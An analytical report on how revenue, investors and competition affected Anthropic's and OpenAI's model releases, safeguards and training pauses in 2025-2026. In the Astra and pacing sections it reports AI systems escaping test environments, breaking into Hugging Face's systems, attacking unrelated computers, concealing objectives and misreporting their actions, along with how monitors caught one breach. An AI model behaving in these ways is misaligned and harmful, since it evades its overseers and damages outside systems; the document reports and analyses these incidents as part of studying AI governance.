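By March 2026 he was giving safety as the deciding reason. He told The Pragmatic Engineer that researchers can examine a model's internal workings and put it through artificial tests, but they also need to see how it behaves "in the wild". He told Platformer that any products Anthropic built had to be related to coding, because that "helps us build better coding models" and helps the company study safety.

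Revenue isn't among these reasons, and Cherny said Anthropic's products exist to serve research. But Anthropic spends so much on computing power that it needs customers, whether or not anyone mentioned this at the meeting. Safety research and revenue both favoured releasing Claude Code, so we can't tell from the decision which mattered more.

There is better evidence that staff approval mattered. The people at the launch review looked at the usage chart, and Cherny cited it as the reason for offering the tool to outsiders. If engineers had ignored the prototype, Anthropic would probably have had no Claude Code to launch that winter, though it would still have wanted a coding product.

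Staff are still the first test users. Orosz reported that in 2025 the team made 60 to 100 internal releases and about one public release each day. Cherny once hid the detailed output of Claude's commands, and colleagues "revolted" within a day. Later the team shortened the list of files that Claude reported reading, and staff used that version for a month before the public got it. Outside developers then complained about the missing details, so the team added a setting to bring them back. Anthropic's engineers had tested the change thoroughly, but they cared less about those details than some customers did.

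### Revenue from coding

Anthropic introduced Claude Code in February 2025 alongside Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that Amodei had delayed for extra biosecurity tests. Willison recalled that the tool was "just a bullet point" in the launch. Anthropic made it generally available in May, and by September the tool's run-rate revenue was above $500 million. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) put that figure at over $2.5 billion, more than double what it had been at the start of the year.

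Anthropic's total revenue grew even faster over the following months. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) gives the company's run rate up to May 2026. Sacra's *Anthropic* (2026), a profile by an investment-research firm, gives later figures, including an estimate for October.

| Date | Anthropic's run rate |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | $1 billion |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion |
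| February 2026 | $14 billion |
| April 2026 | $30 billion |
| May 2026 | $47 billion |
| July 2026 | $65 billion |
| October 2026 | $80 billion |

A run rate can exaggerate a good month because it multiplies that month's revenue by 12. Willison (2026) noted that an extra $500 million in one month adds $6 billion to the annual figure. In April OpenAI's chief revenue officer alleged in a leaked memo that Anthropic had overstated its run rate by billions, according to Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown*. Willison thought the figures were trustworthy because lying to investors would be securities fraud.

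The prospectus for Anthropic's public offering later supported him. It showed revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, compared with $1.2 billion a year earlier, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. About $11.6 billion of that came in the second quarter, equivalent to $46 billion a year, which is close to the run rate announced in May. This makes it unlikely that the run rate was simply exaggerated, though it can't settle a dispute about accounting methods.

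Coding's share of this money is harder to determine. In February, Claude Code accounted for about 18% of the total run rate ($2.5 billion out of $14 billion). Coding's full share was larger, because some companies build their own coding tools on Claude. Axios named Anthropic's coding tools as the main reason for the jump to $30 billion.

Anthropic also depends heavily on a few buyers. Its five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, Nolan reported. Nearly half of its revenue came through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it. If a large customer's engineers prefer a rival's model, Anthropic can therefore lose more revenue than it would from thousands of disappointed individual subscribers.

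Enforcing usage policies can also cost a company revenue. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be violating its policies. At that rate, violators would have contributed roughly $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion in the first half of the year. This isn't evidence that Anthropic ignored the violations, since it did identify these customers.

### From customers' money to the next model

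In principle, revenue from satisfied customers funds computing power, which helps Anthropic build a better model and win more customers. The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others.

Customers' payments now cover nearly all of Anthropic's current costs, including computing. In the first half of 2026, the company had an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion, but its operations generated cash for the first time, a total of $3.9 billion. But *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. At the first half's rate, cash from operations would take about a century to cover those commitments.

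Anthropic is therefore relying on much faster growth and on investors to meet those commitments. It had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, so up to then customers had paid for more of its spending than investors had. In May it raised $65 billion in one round, as its run rate passed $47 billion. It is safe to infer that the growth in coding revenue persuaded those investors. Satisfied customers have therefore helped pay for computing power directly, and have probably also attracted investment that Anthropic can spend on more of it.

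Serving more users also takes more computing power. By April 2026 demand was straining Anthropic's capacity, and customers faced tighter usage limits and occasional outages. Chips that are answering customers' requests can't train new models at the same time, so until new data centres open, a popular product may slow the research that its revenue is meant to fund.

Claude Code also contributes to new models, because the people building them use it. Cherny told The Pragmatic Engineer that by early 2026 Claude Code was writing about 80% of Anthropic's code on average. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a possible later stage called "closing the loop", in which agents could build and train models themselves, and warns that this might increase the risk of people losing control of AI.

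According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus makes closing the loop the core of Anthropic's business plan and claims that the company will lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, commercial pressure pushes Anthropic towards a capability it considers dangerous. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code’* that Cherny, when asked whether the speed of progress worried him, said yes and called it "one of the big risks for AI".

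The model failures that customers encounter may also feed into the loop. Rahul Sengottuvelu, chief technology officer of the financial software company Ramp, described in Anthropic's promotional interview *Office Hours* giving difficult problems from Ramp's own code to Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's 2026 models. He said it was important to know where a model fails, because he wants his staff to try those problems on the next release. Cherny said he also gave every new model a set of tests, and that Fable was the first to pass them all.

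These tests help customers find out quickly whether a new model is worth paying for. There is documentation that customers keep hard problems ready for the next model, but neither man said that Anthropic also collects the failed tasks and trains on them.

Sengottuvelu said Ramp also tries to build products for the models that will be available in three to six months, because a product designed for today's model may be out of date by the time it is finished. Customers who plan this way have a reason to be annoyed if the next model is late. This is an indirect form of commercial pressure, and there is no evidence that it has changed any release date.

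Dissatisfaction can also slow the loop. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% in the third quarter of 2026, after growing by 144% in the second. Mowshowitz thought the company had gone through a difficult period, when developers disliked several of its Opus models and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Others attributed the slower growth to the season. Growing 47% in a quarter would still be fast for most companies, but Anthropic's spending plans assume continued rapid growth.

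### Do engineers know when a tool helps them?

An experiment from the period when Anthropic launched Claude Code found that experienced programmers badly misjudged how much AI helped them. This is surprising because engineers ought to be better judges of an AI tool than someone asking a chatbot about a family quarrel. A program that doesn't work often fails within seconds, while bad personal advice may take months to go wrong.

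METR (2026) reports on a trial it ran between February and June 2025, in which 16 open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to either allow or forbid AI use. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, the same generation of models that powered early versions of Claude Code. METR found that AI made tasks take 19% longer, but the developers believed afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%.

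The developers may have benefited in another way, since correcting Claude's code could be less tiring than writing it from scratch, even if it takes longer. But they were asked about time, and they thought the tool had sped them up when it had slowed them down. A company that surveyed them before a launch would have been told that the tool was saving a fifth of their working hours.

That result is now mainly of historical interest because the models have improved so much. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks.

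| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Ten of the same developers, from August 2025 | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| New developers, from August 2025 | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

(METR describes the second result as a "speedup of -18%", meaning that tasks took less time.) Both of the later ranges include zero, so these results alone don't establish that AI saved time.

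METR thinks the real time savings were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and one developer from the first trial was torn about returning because "I really like using AI!" METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to say no. Among those who did take part, between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it.

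When developers keep some tasks out of a study, the study can understate how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour by hand. AI would save 10% of the time on half of them and 50% on the rest, for an average saving of 30%. If she keeps 40 of the tasks with large savings out of the study, the average saving on the remaining 60 is only about 17%.

This correction assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up. METR reports that they held back tasks where they expected AI to save a lot of time, but such expectations were unreliable in the first trial. Developers might also hold back tasks that are tedious to do by hand, even if AI saves little time on them. Refusing to work without AI is therefore very strong evidence that developers like the tools, but weaker evidence that the tools make them faster. METR still judged from conversations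 with participants that AI was probably helping developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, which seems right given how much the tools had improved.

It also became harder to define the time a task takes. Developers who run several agents at once often do other work while they wait, so the hours they record for one task may include work on another. Recorded times also don't capture differences in the work itself. Some developers told METR that the quality of their work differed with and without AI, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. Others said they attempted different kinds of tasks when they had AI agents.

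METR also surveyed 349 technical workers in 2026. Surveys can reach far more people than a trial, and nobody has to give up AI to answer one. But they measure what people believe about their own productivity, and the developers in the first trial had misjudged theirs.

### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic reports much larger gains than either trial would suggest. According to Orosz, pull requests per engineer rose 67% as Anthropic's engineering staff doubled. He noted that such growth usually lowers this number because experienced staff have to train newcomers. In early 2026 Cherny told The Light Cone that productivity per engineer had risen 150% since Claude Code came out.

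At METR's figure of 18% less time per task, a developer could finish about 22% more tasks in the same hours. At 38% less time, the most favourable end of the range for the returning developers, the gain would be about 61%, which is close to Anthropic's rise in pull requests. Cherny's 150% increase would require each task to take 60% less time.

Anthropic's engineers might gain more than METR's volunteers because they have unlimited access, help design the tool and use new models before the public does. Cherny says one of these models, Opus 4.5, began writing all of his code as soon as he tried it. He also told Platformer that he works on fairly simple, recent code, and that Claude still makes mistakes in the large, complicated systems many customers have.

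However, Anthropic has no comparison group, and people can produce more pull requests by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. The company acknowledged a similar problem in 2026, when it reported that its code output had grown about eightfold but cautioned that this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because counting lines of code rewards quantity over quality. Lichtenberg reported that once Claude was writing most of the code, reviewing it became the main constraint, and Anthropic assigned teams of Claude agents to that job too, with a person giving final approval.

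Customers' spending is a partial check on the engineers' enthusiasm. But at the 2025 average of $6 a day, a developer earning METR's $50 an hour would need to save only about seven minutes a day to cover the cost. Many companies could reasonably pay that much for a modest gain, or for one their engineers had only imagined. Larger bills are stronger evidence because they give companies good reason to check what they are getting. By February 2026, more than 500 customers were spending over $1 million a year with Anthropic.

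Cherny recommends that customers run "shootouts", in which one team uses Claude Code, another works without it, and the company compares the two on speed, security and polish. Anthropic would have trouble running one itself, because nearly all its technical staff use Claude Code every day and, if they are like METR's volunteers, many would refuse to join the team without it.

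## Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026

In 2022, Anthropic held back the first Claude without announcing it, before anyone knew how much a chatbot could earn. In April 2026, it publicly held back another model, Claude Mythos Preview. By then it had a run rate of $30 billion and a good idea of how much a frontier model was worth. By June, it was selling a model of the same class to the general public.

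### A model for selected organisations

Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview because the model was much better at hacking than earlier models. It gave access only to selected organisations, which used the model to secure their software in a programme called Project Glasswing. They could then fix some weaknesses before attackers had a comparable model.

The research group Epoch AI checked the claim against public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice. This still supports the restriction, because attackers can exploit flaws that others have found and published if victims are slow to install the fix.

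In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Mythos Preview had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" and that biological risks might soon follow.

A head start helps defenders only if they repair the flaws they find. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list of AI-found flaws, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. On those figures, maintainers had fixed about 4% by November, five months after Anthropic began selling a similar model to the public.

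It's hard to say how much revenue Anthropic gave up. A general release would probably have sold well, but the company was short of computing power that spring and might have had to ration a large new model anyway. Calling a model too good at hacking for general sale is also effective advertising. The lost revenue may therefore have been smaller than it looked, but neither point makes the safety reason a pretext, since Epoch AI confirmed part of it.

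### Fable 5 and its safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public on 9 June (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The model's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.

This arrangement let Anthropic restrict particular requests instead of particular customers. A programmer could use the strongest model for nearly everything, while someone who seemed to be planning a cyberattack would get answers from a model less able to help. That is a sensible way to sell a model that is dangerous in only a few subjects. But the safeguards have to detect danger from what people type, and when they flag a harmless request, a customer who paid for the best model gets an answer from a weaker one.

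Eight days before the launch, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. The timing alone is weak evidence that either influenced the other, because a share offering and a frontier model each take months to prepare.

Anthropic itself decided that Fable 5's safeguards were good enough for general release. That same month, Amodei argued that companies should not make such decisions alone. He proposed that qualified outsiders test powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse a release if the risks were unacceptable.

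### Customers' complaints and the September versions

Customers complained that Fable refused legitimate requests and cost too much, and that Anthropic required businesses to let it store their data. In early September, the company released updated versions of Fable and Mythos to address these complaints, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*. Anthropic said the safeguards would intervene 85% less often on medical and biology questions, and that some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

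The cause is well documented in this case, since the changes matched the complaints. That week OpenAI was more cautious with its new model, GPT-6 Astra. It limited Astra's most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers and warned customers that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. But OpenAI was only beginning a wide release, while Anthropic had almost three months of experience with Fable's false alarms.

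Readers can't tell from Anthropic's percentages whether the company reduced false alarms or weakened protection. Suppose customers ask a million medical and biology questions, 100 of them dangerous. The original filter stops 95 of the dangerous questions and 20,000 harmless ones. Anthropic could replace it with either of two filters.

| Filter | Dangerous questions stopped | Harmless questions stopped | Total interventions |
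|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95 | 20,000 | 20,095 |
| More accurate | 95 | 2,919 | 3,014 |
| More lenient | 40 | 2,974 | 3,014 |

Both replacements intervene 85% less often, and customers would be equally pleased with them. But the more accurate filter lets through five dangerous questions, while the more lenient one lets through 60. Dangerous questions are so rare that even a filter that missed all of them could intervene 85% less often. Testers could tell the filters apart only by giving each one the same set of dangerous questions and counting how many it missed.

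In cybersecurity, a company's security engineer and a criminal may use the same words to ask for help breaking into the same program. Unless Anthropic knows who is asking, it can't tell whether blocking the request is a false alarm or protects against an attack.

Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, is less reassuring than the September figures. The company wrote that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people had already circumvented them, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). The company also wrote that its most capable models had proved able to give meaningful help to people trying to develop chemical or biological weapons. A filter that missed a few more questions could therefore allow real harm.

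These admissions don't show that the September changes weakened the safeguards. Most people who ask medical questions are patients, students and doctors, so the reduction must have been almost entirely in false alarms. It remains unknown how much protection was also lost.

Anthropic also introduced a system for monitoring business customers' use without storing their data. Stored conversations can help investigators trace an attack after it happens, or notice that someone has split a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions over several weeks. A system that stores less has to detect more of this misuse as it happens. Data storage seems to have remained a commercial problem. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic discussed it in the prospectus and listed it among the reasons for its weak third quarter.

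### Amodei's call for a slower pace

A few days after the updated versions came out, an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned that frontier AI companies were "gambling with our lives", according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*. The researcher, Coxon, had joined earlier that year because of the company's reputation for safety. According to the website The State of AI, he told the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. His account is insider evidence of commercial pressure in general, but it doesn't concern any particular release.

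On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems, including some unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable but equally badly behaved swarm could take over the entire internet.

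He also said he hadn't supported a slowdown in 2023 because he thought companies would have learned little from the extra time. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone seriously or act coherently in the world. Current models, by contrast, were a "gold mine" for safety research.

His plan had three parts:

- AI companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees, so that they could check safety practices and report incidents.
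- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where competition law stood in the way.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators regardless of what others did, but the rest depended on other companies or governments. Amodei added that pacing didn't mean halting training or technical progress, so the essay left Anthropic free to release new models.

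In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial incentives were driving a dangerous race, but objected to letting Amodei set its speed. He pointed out that Anthropic was "currently winning that AI race" and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown that applied to everyone could help the leader stay ahead.

That objection is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to write the rules, but it is less convincing as an explanation of the essay. Altman and SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, both responded favourably, which would be odd if only Anthropic stood to gain. Anthropic's lead was also shrinking by then.

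### Astra's gains and the share offering

Six days after the essay, Reuters reported that Anthropic was considering releasing a new model before its share offering to counter OpenAI's momentum. OpenAI had released Astra on 3 September, and it was selling well to businesses. The story, which The Straits Times republished as *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026), cited three unnamed people as its sources for the plan.

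It included two measures of Astra's success. Among businesses whose spending Ramp tracked, about 13% of AI spending went to Astra and about 8% to Claude Fable. OpenRouter customers had spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's in the previous week, for the first time in more than two and a half years.

Neither comparison shows that OpenAI had overtaken Anthropic overall. The Ramp figures compare individual models, and Anthropic also sells the cheaper Opus, Sonnet and Haiku lines. The OpenRouter figure covers one week on one service. In July Anthropic's run rate had been above $65 billion and OpenAI's above $40 billion. But investors were deciding how much to pay for Anthropic's future growth, so a recent shift mattered more to them than usual.

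The investors disagreed about the shift. Some told Reuters they were re-evaluating Anthropic's position as the leading provider of AI to businesses. Others saw no significant threat, because Anthropic's lead was large and big companies are slow to change suppliers. Several thought cheaper open-weight models could be a bigger challenge. Meta, one of Anthropic's largest customers, was also looking to use Claude less as it developed more of its own AI.

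Hsiao (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly weighs a new model, outside safety auditors*, wrote that Anthropic had to show investors that Claude was still competitive, while preserving its reputation by showing that it was willing to move more slowly than it could. OpenAI had less need to impress stock market investors that autumn. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Altman confirmed that OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026 and said safety concerns made it a bad time to do so.

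On 9 November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to the public. It also offered Mythos 5.2, which uses the same underlying model, to organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research that applied for access. Fable has strong safeguards in both fields, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.2 first when the model ran at its highest setting.

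Ten days later Anthropic went public in the largest offering on record, with 980 million shares priced at $83 each, about $81 billion in all, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares closed their first day up 17%, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion.

### The pause of 30 November

Eleven days after the offering, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted better security for its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and a model better aligned with its developers' intentions. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

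Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to areas such as alignment. Smaller-scale research continued, and customers could still buy all of Anthropic's existing models.

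Anthropic's September safeguards were less intrusive for customers, but less than three months later the company paused new releases until it could improve its filters. The pause shows that Anthropic saw a limit to what its current safeguards could contain. The September filters may still have been strong enough for Fable, since a stronger model needs better ones.

### What Anthropic had told investors

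Anthropic seems to have disclosed the training delay before it sold its shares, although these dates could be read the other way. On the day of the offering, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported that Anthropic had already disclosed in its prospectus that it had put off pre-training a new frontier model, apparently the same delay. Anthropic also warned that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue growth.

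In the disclosure, Anthropic told investors it was protecting the weights from theft, which any shareholder would want because a thief could copy a very expensive asset. Amodei's essay added alignment as a reason. It's less clear whether the company had also decided before the offering to pause general releases.

The prospectus is useful evidence because investors can sue over false or misleading statements in it. The State of AI argued that talking about catastrophe had carried little risk for Anthropic, and had even helped its brand, until the company had to do so under legal liability. Anthropic devoted about 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages to risks. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company said its models had become better at concealing their objectives or behaviour, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline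 as a result".

Lawyers also encourage companies to list every conceivable danger, because investors find it harder to sue over a risk they were warned about. The length of the list is therefore weak evidence of how worried managers are. An event that has already happened, such as a training delay, is stronger evidence.

Mowshowitz thought the prospectus understated both the danger and how much Anthropic would give up to reduce it. He read it as ruling out pacing by Anthropic alone, except for the outside evaluators. The November measures went further than that, and further than Anthropic's safety framework required after it dropped its pause commitment in February.

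Outside shareholders can't simply vote for faster releases. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a company they control, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can choose a majority of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI and the interests of people its conduct affects. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that this status could lead some investors to value the shares less.

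Investors can still put pressure on Anthropic through its share price, because a lower price would make it more expensive to raise money for the computing power the company has promised to buy. So far the pause doesn't seem to have hurt the share price. The shares fell below the offer price within a week of the listing, but by 4 December, four days after the announcement, they were about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune. Many other things affect a newly listed stock, so this is weak evidence that investors approved.

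### Investor pressure or finished safety work?

The order of events alone doesn't show why Anthropic released Fable 5.2 when it did. Reuters didn't name the model its sources described, and the sources could have meant Opus 5.5 instead, which Anthropic was recommending for most coding and office work by November.

If the people familiar with the plan did mean Fable 5.2, the case for commercial pressure is fairly strong. They linked the plan to Astra and the offering seven weeks before the launch, so they weren't inventing a motive to fit later events. Anthropic then had a top-ranked model to show investors ten days before it sold them shares. The pause also came just after a launch, when a company has least need of a new model.

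In the same report, one source said Anthropic was evaluating the model's safety as it decided whether to release it, which gives some support to the view that the company was waiting for safety work to finish. A company concerned only with Astra would have wanted to launch as soon as possible, and seven weeks is a long time in this market. But Anthropic may have spent those weeks improving the model's performance. A safety test that Fable 5.2 failed in September and passed in November would be much better evidence.

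Anthropic also reconsidered the date of its offering. Reuters had earlier reported that marketing would begin in mid-October at the earliest, but by 18 September the company was considering waiting until after the elections in early November. Managers may have scheduled either the launch or the offering around the other.

I'd guess that both explanations are partly right. Astra and the offering probably made managers want a new model that autumn, while safety tests probably determined whether they could have one. If so, commercial pressure affected the release date but didn't lower the safety standard.

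To test that account, outsiders would need to know what standard Anthropic set for Fable 5.2 before Astra came out and whether that standard changed afterwards.

### What a six-week delay achieves

*Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, whose scenario Gan used, gives a median estimate that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days. By that estimate, the world gains about one day for every two or three weeks that Anthropic waits. This is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its rivals haven't agreed to wait.

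Anthropic has much more to lose from the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up half of it.

The estimate covers only the timing of dangerous capabilities, so it leaves out the benefits Amodei gave as his reasons for the delay. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without Anthropic's filters, so preventing one theft might be worth far more than three days. Moving 100 people to safety work could also matter more than the delay itself if they stay there after January.

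Amodei's larger hope is that other companies will copy Anthropic. He wrote that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in it. This is commercial pressure in favour of safety, exerted by skilled staff instead of customers. It probably works best for practices that require little sacrifice, such as giving evaluators access. A rival that copied the six-week delay would lose ground to competitors, and Amodei isn't relying on recruits to bring that about. He also asked Congress for rules that would apply to every frontier company (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

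## OpenAI's pauses around GPT-6 Astra

Before Anthropic announced its delay in November 2026, OpenAI had twice paused training of its strongest models. It had also slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra, whose success unsettled some of Anthropic's investors, and kept Astra's most powerful hacking abilities from most customers. These decisions are the strongest evidence that companies don't always give in to commercial pressure. OpenAI began slowing down in a summer when Anthropic was earning more and both companies were preparing to go public.

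| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped or limited | What went on |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Internal work on Astra that fell short of new security rules | Work on Astra that met the rules |
| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | Some other research, under new controls |
| 3 September | Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities, except for a small group of testers | General release of Astra |
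| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Sales of existing models, including Astra |

### From the first warning to the launch

In July, OpenAI's models escaped a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. Astra was not involved, but a few weeks later it did unexpectedly well on OpenAI's own hacking tests.

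Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model's hacking ability is "Critical" if the model can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. No earlier model had gone beyond the level below, "High". On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra.

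The framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. A White House official said the company had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release. OpenAI still intended to release the model eventually.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed the two-week pause on 18 August, describing it in the past tense. It gave both the July incident and Astra's test results as reasons for slowing down. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold until OpenAI restarted it on 28 August.

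OpenAI wrote that the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not say how much money they cost. It estimated that monitoring a model added about 20% to the computing power needed to run it. If OpenAI's computing capacity were fixed, it could do about 17% less of the monitored work, because work that used to take 100 units of computing power would now take 120. That is equivalent to losing 61 days a year, more than twice the combined length of the two pauses. The actual overhead varies a lot between kinds of work, and OpenAI can buy more chips, but permanent monitoring may still set back its work more than the pauses did.

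OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, two days before the launch. The company planned to offer advanced cybersecurity work first to a small group of testers and then to more defenders through an access programme. It admitted that the safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately wanted. In ChatGPT, a user might have to review a flagged action before the task could continue, while in software built on OpenAI's models the task would stop.

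According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also prevent some businesses and public agencies from fixing weaknesses in their own systems. These were willing customers with a good reason to want the full model. OpenAI soon moved to serve them, announcing GPT-6 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work, on 5 November.

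Four weeks passed between the first warning and the launch, but that isn't necessarily the length of the delay, because OpenAI hadn't published a planned release date.

### The second pause and a withheld model

On 20 September, an AI agent in training found a limited way to reach the internet from an environment that should have been closed. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's safety rules, the monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking it three minutes later. But OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job.

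In August, OpenAI had said it expected staff to pause the activity if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, but only for the most serious alerts. So either staff gave this alert a lower priority or they missed the target. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days while it looked for the cause and added two independent layers of protection.

The breach was smaller than July's, but OpenAI's response was broad. The company paused while Astra was winning business customers, risking some of its momentum. It later said the pause had hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). But OpenAI had launched Astra less than three weeks earlier and, like Anthropic in November, had little immediate need for a new model. The incident also showed that the protections OpenAI added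 over the summer still had a gap.

At the end of September OpenAI held back another model because it hadn't met the company's safety threshold. The concerns were whether the model did only what users had authorised and accurately reported what it had done. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected responses from British academics. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called it "great news" that a company would halt a launch over poor test results, but said such decisions shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted enforceable, government-led rules, and complained that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see".

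Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it "peculiar that we even debate this", since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He is right that OpenAI deserves no special praise for obeying its own safety threshold, but a company that always gave in to commercial pressure would have released the model anyway. A poor result on a safety test was enough to stop this launch, whereas in April 2025 OpenAI launched HH despite its own testers' doubts because the A/B test looked good.

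### The postponed share offering

On 11 September, Sam Altman told Fortune that OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026. "Given everything happening with safety", he said, it would be "an ill-advised moment". He also said that OpenAI had to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

OpenAI was already leaning towards delaying its public offering until 2027 before the July incident, according to a New York Times report that The Decoder relayed in June. Its advisers worried about volatile technology shares and the poor performance of SpaceX's stock after its own offering. The main reason for the delay seemed to be that Altman wanted a valuation of $1 trillion, up from $730 billion in the last private round. The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public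 offering* added that Anthropic's growth looked stronger and that OpenAI was still burning cash. Altman had also told staff that progress on self-improving AI might give the company good reasons to stay private for a while.

Safety concerns therefore can't have started the delay, though they may have been decisive in the end. Waiting also hurt OpenAI less than it might have, because private investors were still willing to fund the company. By late September it was planning to raise $30 billion at a valuation well above the one Altman had wanted in June.

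Whatever the motive, staying private may still have made the September pause easier, because OpenAI had no share price to protect when it stopped training nine days after the interview. But Anthropic announced a longer delay 11 days after its own offering, so being listed doesn't rule out a pause.

### Why did OpenAI slow down?

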